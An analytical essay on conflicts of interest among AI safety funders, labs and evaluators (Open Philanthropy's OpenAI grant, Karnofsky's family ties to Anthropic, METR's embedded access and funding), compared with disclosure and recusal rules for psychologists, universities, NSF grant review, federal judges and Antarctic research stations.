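In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on alignment and serious analysis of future policy problems.

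In two sentences near the end of its published reasons, Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela worked at the payments company Stripe at the time.

The two advisers are the more troubling part of this disclosure. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations best suited to such a partnership, largely because of its technical advisers' views, and it also consulted its advisers about the grant. It didn't explain what Amodei and Christiano had recommended or whether they had recused themselves, so readers couldn't tell how far OpenAI's own employees had influenced the decision to choose it.

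The grant also had a rationale that didn't depend on friendship. Very few organisations were trying to build transformative AI and had the researchers to do it, and a funder worried about the risks had good reason to want influence over one of them. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger arrangement that included general support and a board seat. Open Philanthropy also counted the existing informal relationships as an advantage, because they would make it easier for the two organisations to talk.

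But Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain fully why this grant was so much larger than its others in the field. Readers had to trust its judgment about the size of the grant, even though its personal ties to OpenAI gave them a reason to doubt that judgment. Nobody can now show whether a foundation without those ties would have made the same decision.

### From the shared house to Anthropic

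Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported in March 2026 that Karnofsky and both Amodeis were living in a group house on Delano Avenue in 2016. Infobae, an Argentine news site that drew on the Wall Street Journal, reported that the three had lived since 2013 in the Glen Park house that more than half of Anthropic's founding team passed through. This was probably the same house, since the residents match and the dates are compatible, but neither outlet says so, and the three could have moved together between 2013 and 2016.

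The house also brought Karnofsky into contact with OpenAI's leaders before the grant. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, knew Daniela Amodei from Stripe and often visited. In early 2016 he argued there with Karnofsky and Daniela's brother, Dario, about how much to tell the public about AI. Brockman wanted to inform all Americans, while the other two were wary of broadcasting the most dramatic expectations. Dario joined OpenAI a few months later. The influence went both ways, as Brockman became interested in some effective altruist ideas through Karnofsky.

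Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in 2017, and Brockman recruited her to OpenAI the following year. Karnofsky was then on the board of OpenAI while it employed both his wife and her brother Dario, the research director. The Amodeis later tried to keep Brockman away from OpenAI's work on language models. If a dispute like that had reached the board, Karnofsky would have had to judge his own family or leave the decision to others.

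The siblings left in late 2020 to found Anthropic. Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021, so for a time he helped govern a company while his wife was starting a competitor. At an ordinary company, a director whose spouse's career creates a conflict can often stay on the board by sitting out the relevant decisions. But a rival's plans affect so much of a board's business that a director in this position who recused himself would have little to do.

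Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that the company had not announced the hire but confirmed the details. He was to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models, and report to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He was a plausible choice because he had worked on AI risk for years, and under this arrangement he did not answer directly to his wife or her brother. But Kaplan still had to assess the work of the president's husband, the same difficulty Jack Lewars described in a five-person charity.

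When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each sibling's stake was worth more than $21 billion. Both had pledged 80% of it to charity, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. Anyone at Anthropic who owns shares and works on safety rules may lose money if those rules delay a product. Karnofsky's household has the same conflict on a much larger scale, although the pledges reduce the family's personal stake.

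Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported from the filing that Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025 and his sister $16.41 million, with identical salaries and share awards. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely. A separate trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it.

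American securities rules generally require a company to disclose family relationships among its directors and executives, as well as large payments to their close relatives. The sibling relationship is already public. These accounts deal mostly with the founders' money and votes, and don't make clear what the prospectus discloses about Karnofsky's job and pay.

### What the foundation asks its staff to disclose

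Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, developed detailed rules for its own grantmakers. In a public summary that was online in 2025, it acknowledged that many of its staff had close personal ties to communities that benefited from its grants. Everyone who investigates a possible grant must keep a list of relationships that could affect their work and update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and mentees, wherever these overlap with the investigator's grantmaking.

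The legal team reviews the list, consults the foundation's leaders, and draws up a second list of "material conflicts", which require action. For a mild conflict, the investigator may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant. For a more serious one, an independent reviewer may also assess the application, or the investigator may have to leave the case. The choice depends partly on how close the relationship is and whether a suitable replacement is available. Staff are not penalized for reporting too much, but failing to report a conflict can count against their performance.

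Open Philanthropy's rules go further than many in the field because they include close friends. Apart Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, requires managers to report a romantic or sexual relationship within their reporting line within 48 hours, and has disclosure and recusal rules for hiring and grantmaking, but its policy covers only romance and sex. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars reporters from directly covering a company that employs their spouse, but the news site does not disclose friendships. Open Philanthropy was right to include close friends, since a grantmaker may find it harder to disappoint a friend of ten years than someone they have dated for a month.

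The summary doesn't explicitly mention housemates, although an investigator would presumably report one as a close friend or under the general heading of other interests. A bigger weakness is that its safeguards depend on people inside the foundation. An investigator with a conflict has a manager and a legal team above them. But if the executive director had a conflict, as in 2017, the lawyers would have to judge the person who runs the organisation, unless the board took over.

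### Privacy and public disclosure

Open Philanthropy used to include relevant relationships in its public descriptions of grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped doing so in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the basic case for a grant. It said its thinking about what to publish had changed, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees.

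The privacy concern is reasonable. A junior grantmaker may be dating someone at a charity who hasn't told their family about the relationship. If both are polyamorous, a public notice could expose a third person who has nothing to do with the grant. Publicity would also give staff another reason to keep a relationship secret.

However, internal disclosure protects the foundation's decisions only if its leaders use the information well, and outsiders can't check whether they do. A rejected applicant can't learn that the successful one was the investigator's friend, and researchers can't count such grants. The foundation could provide much of this information without naming anyone if it published each year how many grants involved a material conflict, their total value, and how often someone without a tie made the final decision.

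The argument for privacy is also weaker when the person with the tie is powerful and the grant is large. Karnofsky was taking a seat on OpenAI's board, so the public had a strong interest in knowing about his fiancée's brother. A rule requiring disclosures to name senior people in such cases, but keep junior staff anonymous, would have preserved most of the useful information in the 2017 disclosure.

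### When there is nobody left to step in

Recusal depends on finding someone without a tie to the applicant. Suppose a funder has six reviewers, and each has a personal tie to 15% of applicants. If the ties are independent, the chance that none of the six has a tie to a given applicant is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. At least one reviewer would therefore have to declare a tie in about 62% of applications.

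In about 95% of applications, at least four of the six reviewers would have no tie, so the panel could still decide if the others recused themselves. The chance that all six have a tie is about one in 88,000.

But reviewers who live in the same city, go to the same parties and used to work together will share many friends. At the extreme, all six could have ties to the same 15% of applicants. The table compares these possibilities for 1,000 applications. In the middle row, all six know the same 100 applicants, and each also has independent ties to 50 of the other 900.

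| Reviewers' ties | No reviewer has a tie | Some reviewers have a tie | All six have a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 377 | 623 | 0 |
| Partly shared | 639 | 261 | 100 |
| Identical | 850 | 0 | 150 |

The last row has the most panels without any ties, but it is the worst for recusal because 150 applicants have no impartial reviewer. These applicants are also likely to be the best-connected people in the field, whose applications most need a stranger's opinion. Hiring a seventh reviewer from another country or profession might help them, but hiring one from the same circle would not.

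The table also leaves out ties between the reviewers. A reviewer who has never met an applicant may still know that the applicant is married to a colleague who has just recused themselves. Amber Dawn suggested having someone from a different hub assess each proposal, which would address both problems if the outsider's opinion had real influence on the decision. This would take time, and an outsider may miss weaknesses that are obvious to people who know the work.

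### Why METR's ties matter

This problem is harder for evaluators of AI models, because much of their evidence is secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company lets evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions about it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR, one of these evaluators, would receive access similar to an employee's.

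Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to these publicly. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

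METR had separately spent 11 weeks that late summer and autumn studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out, the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. With the data, readers could check the estimate regardless of what they thought of the people who made it.

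Ian Duncan, a software engineer, raised the question of trust in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had brought the scene to wide attention. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a social scene whose friendships, funding and romantic relationships run through the institutions that ask the public to believe them about AI, though Duncan says it is not a secret society. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial translation of the essay, reports its conclusion that the testers and the tested belong to one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, and calls for mandatory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results and outside oversight.

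The figure of 40 or 50 is hard to assess without knowing who counts as an acquaintance. The summary's claim that the circle has no mechanism for avoiding conflicts of interest is too strong, since both METR and its critics refer to METR's disclosures. But a METR statement quoted in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, supports the concern that testers and the tested are friends. It says some METR staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR added that it worked from Constellation, which also hosts some of those companies' staff.

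That was a candid admission, but readers can't tell from such a general statement whether the people with the ties wrote the assessment. An evaluator who once shared a house with an Anthropic researcher could safely work on an assessment of Google DeepMind. Without identifying anybody, METR could report how many members of each assessment team have close friends or partners at the company concerned, and whether any of them had the final say.

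Gyges argues that an accountant under ordinary audit rules could not examine people they had lived with or dated, and that the accounting firm's managers should not have such a history with the client's managers either. Gyges also rejects Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because METR has no legal powers, has only about 35 employees and stays at Anthropic's discretion. Those three objections don't depend on personal ties between METR's and Anthropic's staff. Amodei's comparison also gave METR a larger role than it had claimed in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. There, METR described its work with AI companies as informal pilots and said it didn't yet have formal arrangements for access.

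### Following the money to METR

The political attack on METR was mostly about money. In a post that drew nearly 5 million views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass called for Congress to investigate METR's finances. Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. On this view, METR's donors gain when Anthropic does well, so METR has a reason to treat the company leniently. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the allegations without checking them.

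Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. These replies address the charge of personal enrichment better than the wider concern. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was as much as 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. A foundation with such a stake can give away much more if Anthropic succeeds, even if nobody there becomes richer.

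METR's donor list makes the link between Anthropic's shares and METR's budget look weaker than Bass suggested. It names the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and many others. It doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but it is incomplete and includes pooled funds, whose original donors are harder to trace. Gyges says that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, an American research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

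METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its policy on employees was once looser. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Barnes added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It still has one such incentive because AI companies give it what it calls significant free tokens to use their models. METR needs this access for its research, and a company could withdraw it.

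*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from another evaluator, Apollo Research, argues instead that companies should pay evaluators fairly, as clients do in established industries. Payment would make an evaluator less dependent on donors with shares in AI companies, but more dependent on keeping its customers happy. Neither model removes the conflict of interest, so it matters a great deal who chooses the evaluator, and at present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own.

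Karnofsky's connections to METR are older and less direct than his connections to Anthropic. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who was Karnofsky's housemate in 2017. Open Philanthropy funded the center while Karnofsky worked at the foundation. Gyges also notes that METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work and that several prominent METR employees used to work for the foundation. Senior people at METR therefore probably know him well, but these links don't give him authority over METR's findings and aren't evidence that he has tried to influence them.

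### Gaps in the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and provides a checklist for doing so. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found several conflicts that the checklist would miss even if a person answered every question accurately.

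In an invented example, a man co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. While the man is testing the company's models, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. The standard asks about shares that belong to a spouse or a dependant, but an adult sister is neither. An honest evaluator could still report all of this under the general duty to disclose, but a checklist is most useful for people who don't recognise their own conflicts or don't want to disclose them.

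One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was discussing a job with the company at the time. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question of whether any of the evaluators also worked for Anthropic. It disclosed the job talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. But an evaluator who hopes to join a company has a strong reason to avoid offending it, and METR could have moved that person to other work until the talks ended.

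The checklist also omits recent employment. Someone who left OpenAI for METR later helped with a report that assessed OpenAI among other companies, and the checklist didn't show their previous job. Such moves are common in a small field; Joe Benton also moved from Anthropic to METR. Former employees know where problems are likely to be, which is a good reason to hire them, but they also have friends at their old company and may still own its shares. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks authors about interests from the previous four years, and the checklist could easily include a similar question.

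A tie to a competitor could distort an assessment in the other direction. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns those shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would still let it assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

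### Whether a tie biases the finding

Defenders of these arrangements can point to a shortage of expertise. Evaluators have to understand how the newest models work and how tests can give misleading results, and many people with that knowledge have worked at AI companies, studied with their employees or taken money from the same donors. Evaluators without such ties might be impartial but fail to notice that a company had tested the wrong thing. Open Philanthropy made the same argument about grants, saying it would miss some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every applicant with a personal connection.

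Despite the shortage, the people with the closest ties don't have to make the final judgement. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and has discussed evaluations with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An insider could explain the evidence to someone from such an organisation, who would then decide whether it supported the conclusion. This would be slower than relying on METR alone, but it would make METR's staff less vulnerable to accusations of favouritism, which they can't easily disprove by themselves.

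Strong social ties evidently didn't prevent METR from criticizing Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk.

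One critical review is limited evidence of impartiality, however. Suppose an impartial evaluator would criticise a weak report nine times in ten, and a biased one six times in ten. If the two were equally likely at the start, one such review raises the chance that the evaluator is impartial from 50% to 60%. Bias may also have more effect on what the evaluator examines, or how long it waits before complaining, than on its verdict.

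The finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is even harder to interpret, because it could support a suspicion either that METR was hostile to Anthropic or that METR favoured it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* made the finding look embarrassing for the company by setting it against Amodei's recent appeal for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may have been pleased by such rapid improvement in its models.

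Independent replication would be a better test. A second team that shares no friends, former colleagues or donors with Anthropic could examine the same internal data and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two teams agreed across several assessments, METR's social ties would matter much less. Anthropic would have to give the second team the evidence it removed from METR's public report, and someone other than Anthropic would have to choose the team.

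## How other close-knit professions handle the same problems

People in many professions also know each other outside work. A psychologist in a small town may treat her son's teacher. Some professors marry other professors, scientists judge grant applications from people they have written papers with, and judges know many of the lawyers who appear before them. Crews at Antarctic research stations live with their colleagues for months and can't leave at will. These settings have different rules about what is forbidden, what people must disclose and who decides doubtful cases, and there is often little evidence that the rules work.

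### Psychologists in small towns

The American Psychological Association (APA) calls overlapping ties "multiple relationships". Under standard 3.05 of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), a psychologist has a multiple relationship if they have a professional role with someone and also have another role in that person's life, or a relationship with someone close to that person. Promising to start such a relationship later counts too. The standard forbids multiple relationships only if they could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's judgement or work, or if they risk exploiting or harming the other person. It states that the rest are not unethical.

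Suppose the only psychologist in a town of 3,000 people treats the only baker for insomnia. She can keep buying his bread, but she shouldn't invest in the bakery, because she might then hesitate to tell him that working through the night is making him ill. If her daughter unexpectedly gets engaged to his son, she has to take reasonable steps to deal with any potential harm, with the baker's interests in mind. She could refer him to someone else, but if the nearest other psychologist is two hours away, continuing to treat him may do him less harm.

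The APA is much stricter about sex. Its standards forbid psychologists to have sex with current clients, with those clients' close relatives and partners, or with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends. They also forbid sex with students and trainees in the psychologist's own department, even if someone else supervises them. These bans apply without proof that a particular relationship did harm. A similar combination would suit AI safety, because a ban on sex with current applicants would cover very few people, while a ban on living with anyone who might one day apply for a grant could cover most of a grantmaker's friends.

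Each psychologist initially judges her own multiple relationships. She doesn't have to register them, and her duty of confidentiality would make a register difficult to keep. If someone complains, the APA can expel a member, and a state licensing board can stop a psychologist from practising whether or not she belongs to the APA. Refusing to cooperate with an ethics investigation is itself a violation.

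The code also bars psychologists from refusing someone a job or promotion solely because that person has made an ethics complaint or is the subject of one, though they may act on the complaint's outcome. AI safety employers could adopt this rule without waiting for a professional body, and it addresses the fear of retaliation that many of TIME's sources described. But the code does not cover "purely private conduct", so it leaves much the same gap around private parties that the AI safety scene has.

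The American Psychological Association (APA) is revising the code. Its draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps the test of likely harm but states that multiple relationships are more common in some settings, including work with communities. It would also require psychologists to disclose, when appropriate, funding and other support that gives them competing interests, and to explain any conflict that emerges later to the people involved. The revision was still a draft in August 2026, when its task force discussed it at a session listed in the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*. Lestina and Walljasper had suggested a replacement for the current wording much earlier, in *Proposed Standard for Multiple Relationships in the APA Ethical Principles of Psychologists* (2007).

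Rural practitioners see a need for flexibility. Elite Learning's *Texas Psychology Ebook Continuing Education*, a training text, cites a 2019 survey of rural social workers in which 90% considered dual relationships inevitable and common. It also mentions a 2023 proposal to call many of these ties "overlapping" relationships, because they are passing encounters rather than continuing involvements. In *Factors Used in Multiple-Relationship Ethical Decisions in a Small University Town*, 25 local practitioners considered hypothetical cases, and most chose to go ahead with the second relationship. They weighed whether the two roles were compatible and whether the professional relationship had clearly ended.

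It is less clear how different small towns are. Helbok (2004) observed in *National Survey of Psychological Practices Across Rural and Urban Communities* that much earlier writing on rural practice rested on theory and practitioners' own experiences. Brill surveyed 96 rural and urban practitioners for *Rural ethics for rural psychologists* and reported no statistically significant differences. But a survey that small can easily miss a real difference. If half the practitioners were rural, and 50% of them did something that only 30% of urban practitioners did, the survey would have about an even chance of detecting the difference.

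Besides the rule itself, access to other professionals seems to matter. *Rural psychologists' responses to multiple-role relationship ethical dilemmas* found less burnout in a national sample of rural psychologists than among mental health practitioners generally. Within the sample, burnout was related to how often psychologists faced conflicting roles, whether they could easily refer clients elsewhere, and whether they had enough chances to consult others. These studies measure what practitioners do and how they feel, so they can't establish whether standard 3.05 protects clients. They do suggest that a grantmaker in a small field would benefit from being able to ask someone outside it for advice.

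### Professors, students and academic couples

The University of California forbids professors to start a romantic or sexual relationship with any student they teach, supervise or evaluate, or should reasonably expect to in the future. If a professor's wife enrols at the university, the couple can stay married, but he can't mark her work.

Some universities have wider bans. Yale and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences forbid professors to have sexual or romantic relationships with any undergraduate, including one studying a different subject. A wide ban is easier to apply because nobody has to predict which courses a student will choose, but it also prevents some relationships in which the professor would never have had power over the student's grades. AI safety funders also have trouble predicting conflicts, since a junior researcher may apply to almost any of them within a year or two.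 But a funder that copied the undergraduate rule would forbid its staff to date most people they met through work.

Academic couples are too common for universities to exclude. Schiebinger, Henderson and Gilmartin's *Dual-Career Academic Couples* (2008) surveyed about 9,000 academics at 13 leading American research universities and found that 36% had an academic partner. The University of California lets close relatives, including spouses, work in the same department but bars them from decisions about each other's appointment, pay or promotion. This works only if they disclose the relationship. If one of them becomes head of the department, the university has deans and other senior staff who can take over decisions about the other, while Jack Lewars's five-person charity has nobody comparable.

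American universities once dealt with such conflicts by refusing to employ both members of a couple, which usually excluded the wife. The physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer, who won a Nobel Prize in 1963, worked for years without a regular salary at universities that employed her husband, partly because of rules against nepotism. If a charity refuses to employ both members of a couple, the more senior partner will usually keep the job, even though the rule may look neutral.

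The number of academic couples shows that universities can function with many overlapping ties, but not that they treat those couples' colleagues fairly. The effect of banning relationships with students is hard to measure. Universities often tighten these bans while improving training and complaints procedures, so a later fall in misconduct could have several causes. A fall in known relationships could mean that couples have become more secretive.

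Bans on romance also do not cover most of a supervisor's power. *Application of the American Psychological Association and Canadian Psychological Association ethics codes* (2026) treats multiple relationships between staff and trainees as inherent in supervision and mentoring in psychology. A doctoral supervisor may teach a student, employ her, write papers with her and later recommend her for jobs. Fellows at MATS can also depend on one mentor in several of these ways. A second referee who has seen the fellow's work would reduce that dependence more than any rule about dating.

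### Scientists who judge one another's grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) asks working scientists to review applications for research funding. Reviewers who know enough to judge a proposal often know the applicant, so the NSF gives them a list of ties that may disqualify them. The list covers the applicant's spouse, parents, children and siblings, anyone who has ever been their thesis adviser or student, and anyone who has worked with them on a paper or project in the past 48 months. It also covers anyone who works at the applicant's university, left it within the past year or is being considered for a job there.

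The NSF's question to reviewers about job discussions would have covered the METR employee who discussed a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company. The question is easy to ask, and reviewers can answer it without having to decide whether they feel biased.

The NSF treats the interests of a reviewer's spouse, legal partner, minor children and any relatives in the household as the reviewer's own. It also asks about other relationships, such as a close friendship, that might affect the reviewer's judgement or appear to a reasonable person to do so. Open Philanthropy's rules also mention close friends. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, has similar rules about close relatives and domestic partners. It considers collaborations from the past three years, compared with four at the NSF.

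A fixed list would disqualify many reviewers in a small field. A safety researcher who publishes four papers a year, each with five new co-authors, would have 80 conflicts after four years. In a scene of several hundred regular members, a panel of such researchers would struggle to find an applicant none of them had worked with. The NSF can often turn to a reviewer in another part of the country or a neighbouring discipline, and AI safety funders can do the same.

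Reviewers tell the NSF, but not the applicants, about their ties, and NSF staff decide whether a reviewer must stay out of a discussion. The panel only gives advice. An NSF programme officer makes a recommendation, which a more senior official normally has to approve. Programme officers must also follow federal ethics rules, which specifically mention members of an employee's household. If an application from a household member would make a reasonable person question the officer's impartiality, the officer must stay out of it unless an ethics official authorises them to take part.

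Evidence from Sweden suggests that recusal alone doesn't remove favouritism. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed 114 applications for medical research fellowships. Reviewers couldn't score applicants they had ties to, but those applicants still received higher scores than equally productive applicants without ties. The remaining reviewers seem to have been generous to their colleagues' associates. In *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008), Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten examined a later round of grants from the same funder and found that applicants with ties to reviewers still had an advantage of about 15%.

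Some of those applicants may have been better in ways that a publication count couldn't measure. But the results fit Lewars's worry about a manager who has to assess the boss's partner. When a reviewer leaves the room, the others know why, and they may later need that reviewer's goodwill for their own friends' applications. A funder would do better to send such applications to somebody who doesn't work with that reviewer, preferably without revealing who the reviewer is.

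### Judges, spouses and relatives

American federal judges follow a law that combines a broad test with a list of particular ties. Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Disqualification of justice, judge, or magistrate judge*, requires a judge to withdraw from any case in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". This test is met if a reasonable person who knew the facts would have doubts, even if no one proves that the judge is biased.

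The list removes some of the need for judgement. According to the text published by GovInfo, a judge can't hear a case if the judge, a spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in one of the parties. The same applies if a party or lawyer in the case is the judge's spouse, a relative of either of them within the third degree, or such a relative's spouse. The third degree includes parents, children, siblings, grandparents, aunts, uncles, nieces and nephews, but not first cousins.

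Owning a single share in a company disqualifies a judge from its cases, although one share could hardly influence anyone. A fixed rule like this is sometimes unnecessary, but it avoids arguments about how much money would sway a particular judge. Congress made the law much stricter in 1974. A government memo from that year, held by the Ford Library Museum, explains that judges must keep themselves informed about their own financial interests, however small, and make a reasonable effort to learn about those of a spouse and of minor children at home.

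Under FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 455*, a judge can't ask the parties to waive a conflict that the statute lists. If the only problem is that people might reasonably question the judge's impartiality, the parties can agree to continue after the judge discloses the facts on the record. A judge who discovers a shareholding after spending a lot of time on a case can usually stay by selling the shares, unless the outcome could substantially affect their value. Selling an asset doesn't remove a conflict involving a brother or a close friend, so this remedy doesn't help with most of the ties in the AI safety scene.

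The judge usually decides first whether to withdraw, which is a weakness, but a party can ask for withdrawal and a higher court can review a refusal. According to the guide to disqualification from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, judges also have a duty to hear the cases assigned to them unless they have a good reason not to, so they can't use a weak tie to escape an unpleasant case. Under the "rule of necessity", a judge with a conflict may hear a case if every other judge has the same conflict. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1980 in a case about federal judges' pay.

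AI safety funders shouldn't be too quick to excuse a conflict of interest by saying that no one else can make the decision. That was true of federal judges in a dispute over their own pay, because every federal judge had an interest in the outcome and only a court could settle the case. When every grantmaker at a foundation knows an applicant, the foundation can still pay someone with no ties to the applicant for an opinion.

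Compliance with the law on judges' shares is easier to check than compliance with most conflict rules because judges have to file financial disclosures. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal compared these disclosures with court records and found that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families held shares. Some judges blamed errors in the systems meant to warn them of conflicts. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the courts to put judges' disclosures online.

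The investigation shows that a clear law with a respected institution behind it can still fail hundreds of times. Reporters found the failures by checking lists that the judges themselves had supplied, which shows the value of publishing such information. Nobody could check friendships this way, because judges don't publish lists of their friends.

### Life on an Antarctic station

The United States has three year-round research stations in Antarctica. At the South Pole, the winter crew normally can't leave for about eight months. If one person harasses another, both may still have to eat in the same dining room. The NSF runs the US programme, but most people there work for a support contractor or one of its subcontractors, so a small community has several employers.

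In April 2020 the NSF hired specialists to examine sexual assault and harassment in its Antarctic programme. In August 2022 it published their report, which drew on interviews, focus groups and a survey. Of the women who answered the survey, 59% said they had experienced harassment or assault in Antarctica, and 72% said such behaviour was a problem there. The specialists concluded that the NSF lacked adequate systems for receiving and responding to reports. They also found that staff distrusted both the NSF and its contractors, and that leaders didn't realise how serious the problem was.

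The NSF introduced most of its reforms over the next two years. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's U.S. Antarctic Program Sexual Harassment Prevention and Response* (2024) lists many of them. In September 2022 the NSF changed its main contract to ban contractors' employees from returning to Antarctica for three years if they had been removed for sexual assault or harassment. It began training people to intervene when they saw harassment, sent a victim advocate to Antarctica for the summer season, and opened a helpline in April 2023. Since July 2023, special agents from the inspector general's office, which is independent of the programme's managers, have responded to reports of crimes.

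The NSF also fitted spyholes in doors, tightened its control of keys and gave field teams more satellite communication equipment. The rules focus on unwanted behaviour and what happens after someone reports it, and the NSF didn't forbid colleagues to date one another.

The inspector general still found a serious weakness in how each employer investigated its own staff without common standards. In February 2023, people at McMurdo told inspectors that punishments were inconsistent and that those who reported harassment faced retaliation. HR departments didn't tell complainants the results of investigations or whether their harasser could come back. Staff from two subcontractors said they were limited in what they could tell victims and other companies' HR departments. AI safety has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a man who loses one job for harassment may move to an organisation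 whose managers don't know why he left.

In 2024 the NSF commissioned a second survey. It invited 2,760 people who had worked in Antarctica in the 2022 to 2024 seasons, and 679 took part (NSF 2025). The survey listed 23 specific behaviours, from offensive sexual jokes to rape, so people didn't have to decide for themselves what counted as harassment. Of the 521 who completed this part, 212 (40.7%) had experienced at least one of the behaviours. The figure was 57.3% for women and 27.2% for men. Sexual harassment or stalking affected 35.3%, and 2.5% reported behaviour the survey classed as sexual assault.

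Women were more likely than men to respond. If the sample had matched the proportions of women and men the NSF invited, the overall rate would have been about 36%. The missing responses create much more uncertainty, because the rate among all 2,760 could be anywhere from 8% to 89%, though neither extreme is likely.

Of the victims, 52% said their most recent incident happened outside working hours, and 41% said it happened in a common area where people socialised. Supervisors were responsible in 17.6% of cases. A policy that covered only managers and only working hours would therefore have missed most of these incidents.

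About 90% of respondents knew about the policies on assault and harassment, and 85% knew how to report an incident, but only 40% of victims had told anyone. The NSF report gives the official reporting rate as 20.2%, in one place as a share of all victims and in another as a share of those who had told someone. On the second reading, only about 8% of victims reported officially. Many thought the behaviour wasn't serious enough to mention, although 61% of victims felt uncomfortable about seeing the person responsible.

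The 59% of women in the 2022 report and the 57% in the later survey don't show whether the reforms worked, because the two surveys used different questions and the second covered some incidents from before the reforms. A successful campaign could also raise the measured rate by making people more willing to recognise and disclose harassment. Nobody can say whether Antarctica has become safer until the NSF repeats the survey, which it plans to do periodically, using the 2024 results as a baseline.

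The inspector general suggested using the next support contract to set common standards for contractors, and the NSF accepted both of the review's recommendations. The new contract, with KBR, began in June 2026. The NSF announcement describes a 20-year agreement worth up to $8 billion. A contract that large puts the NSF in a strong position to demand harassment standards, but the announcement doesn't mention any.

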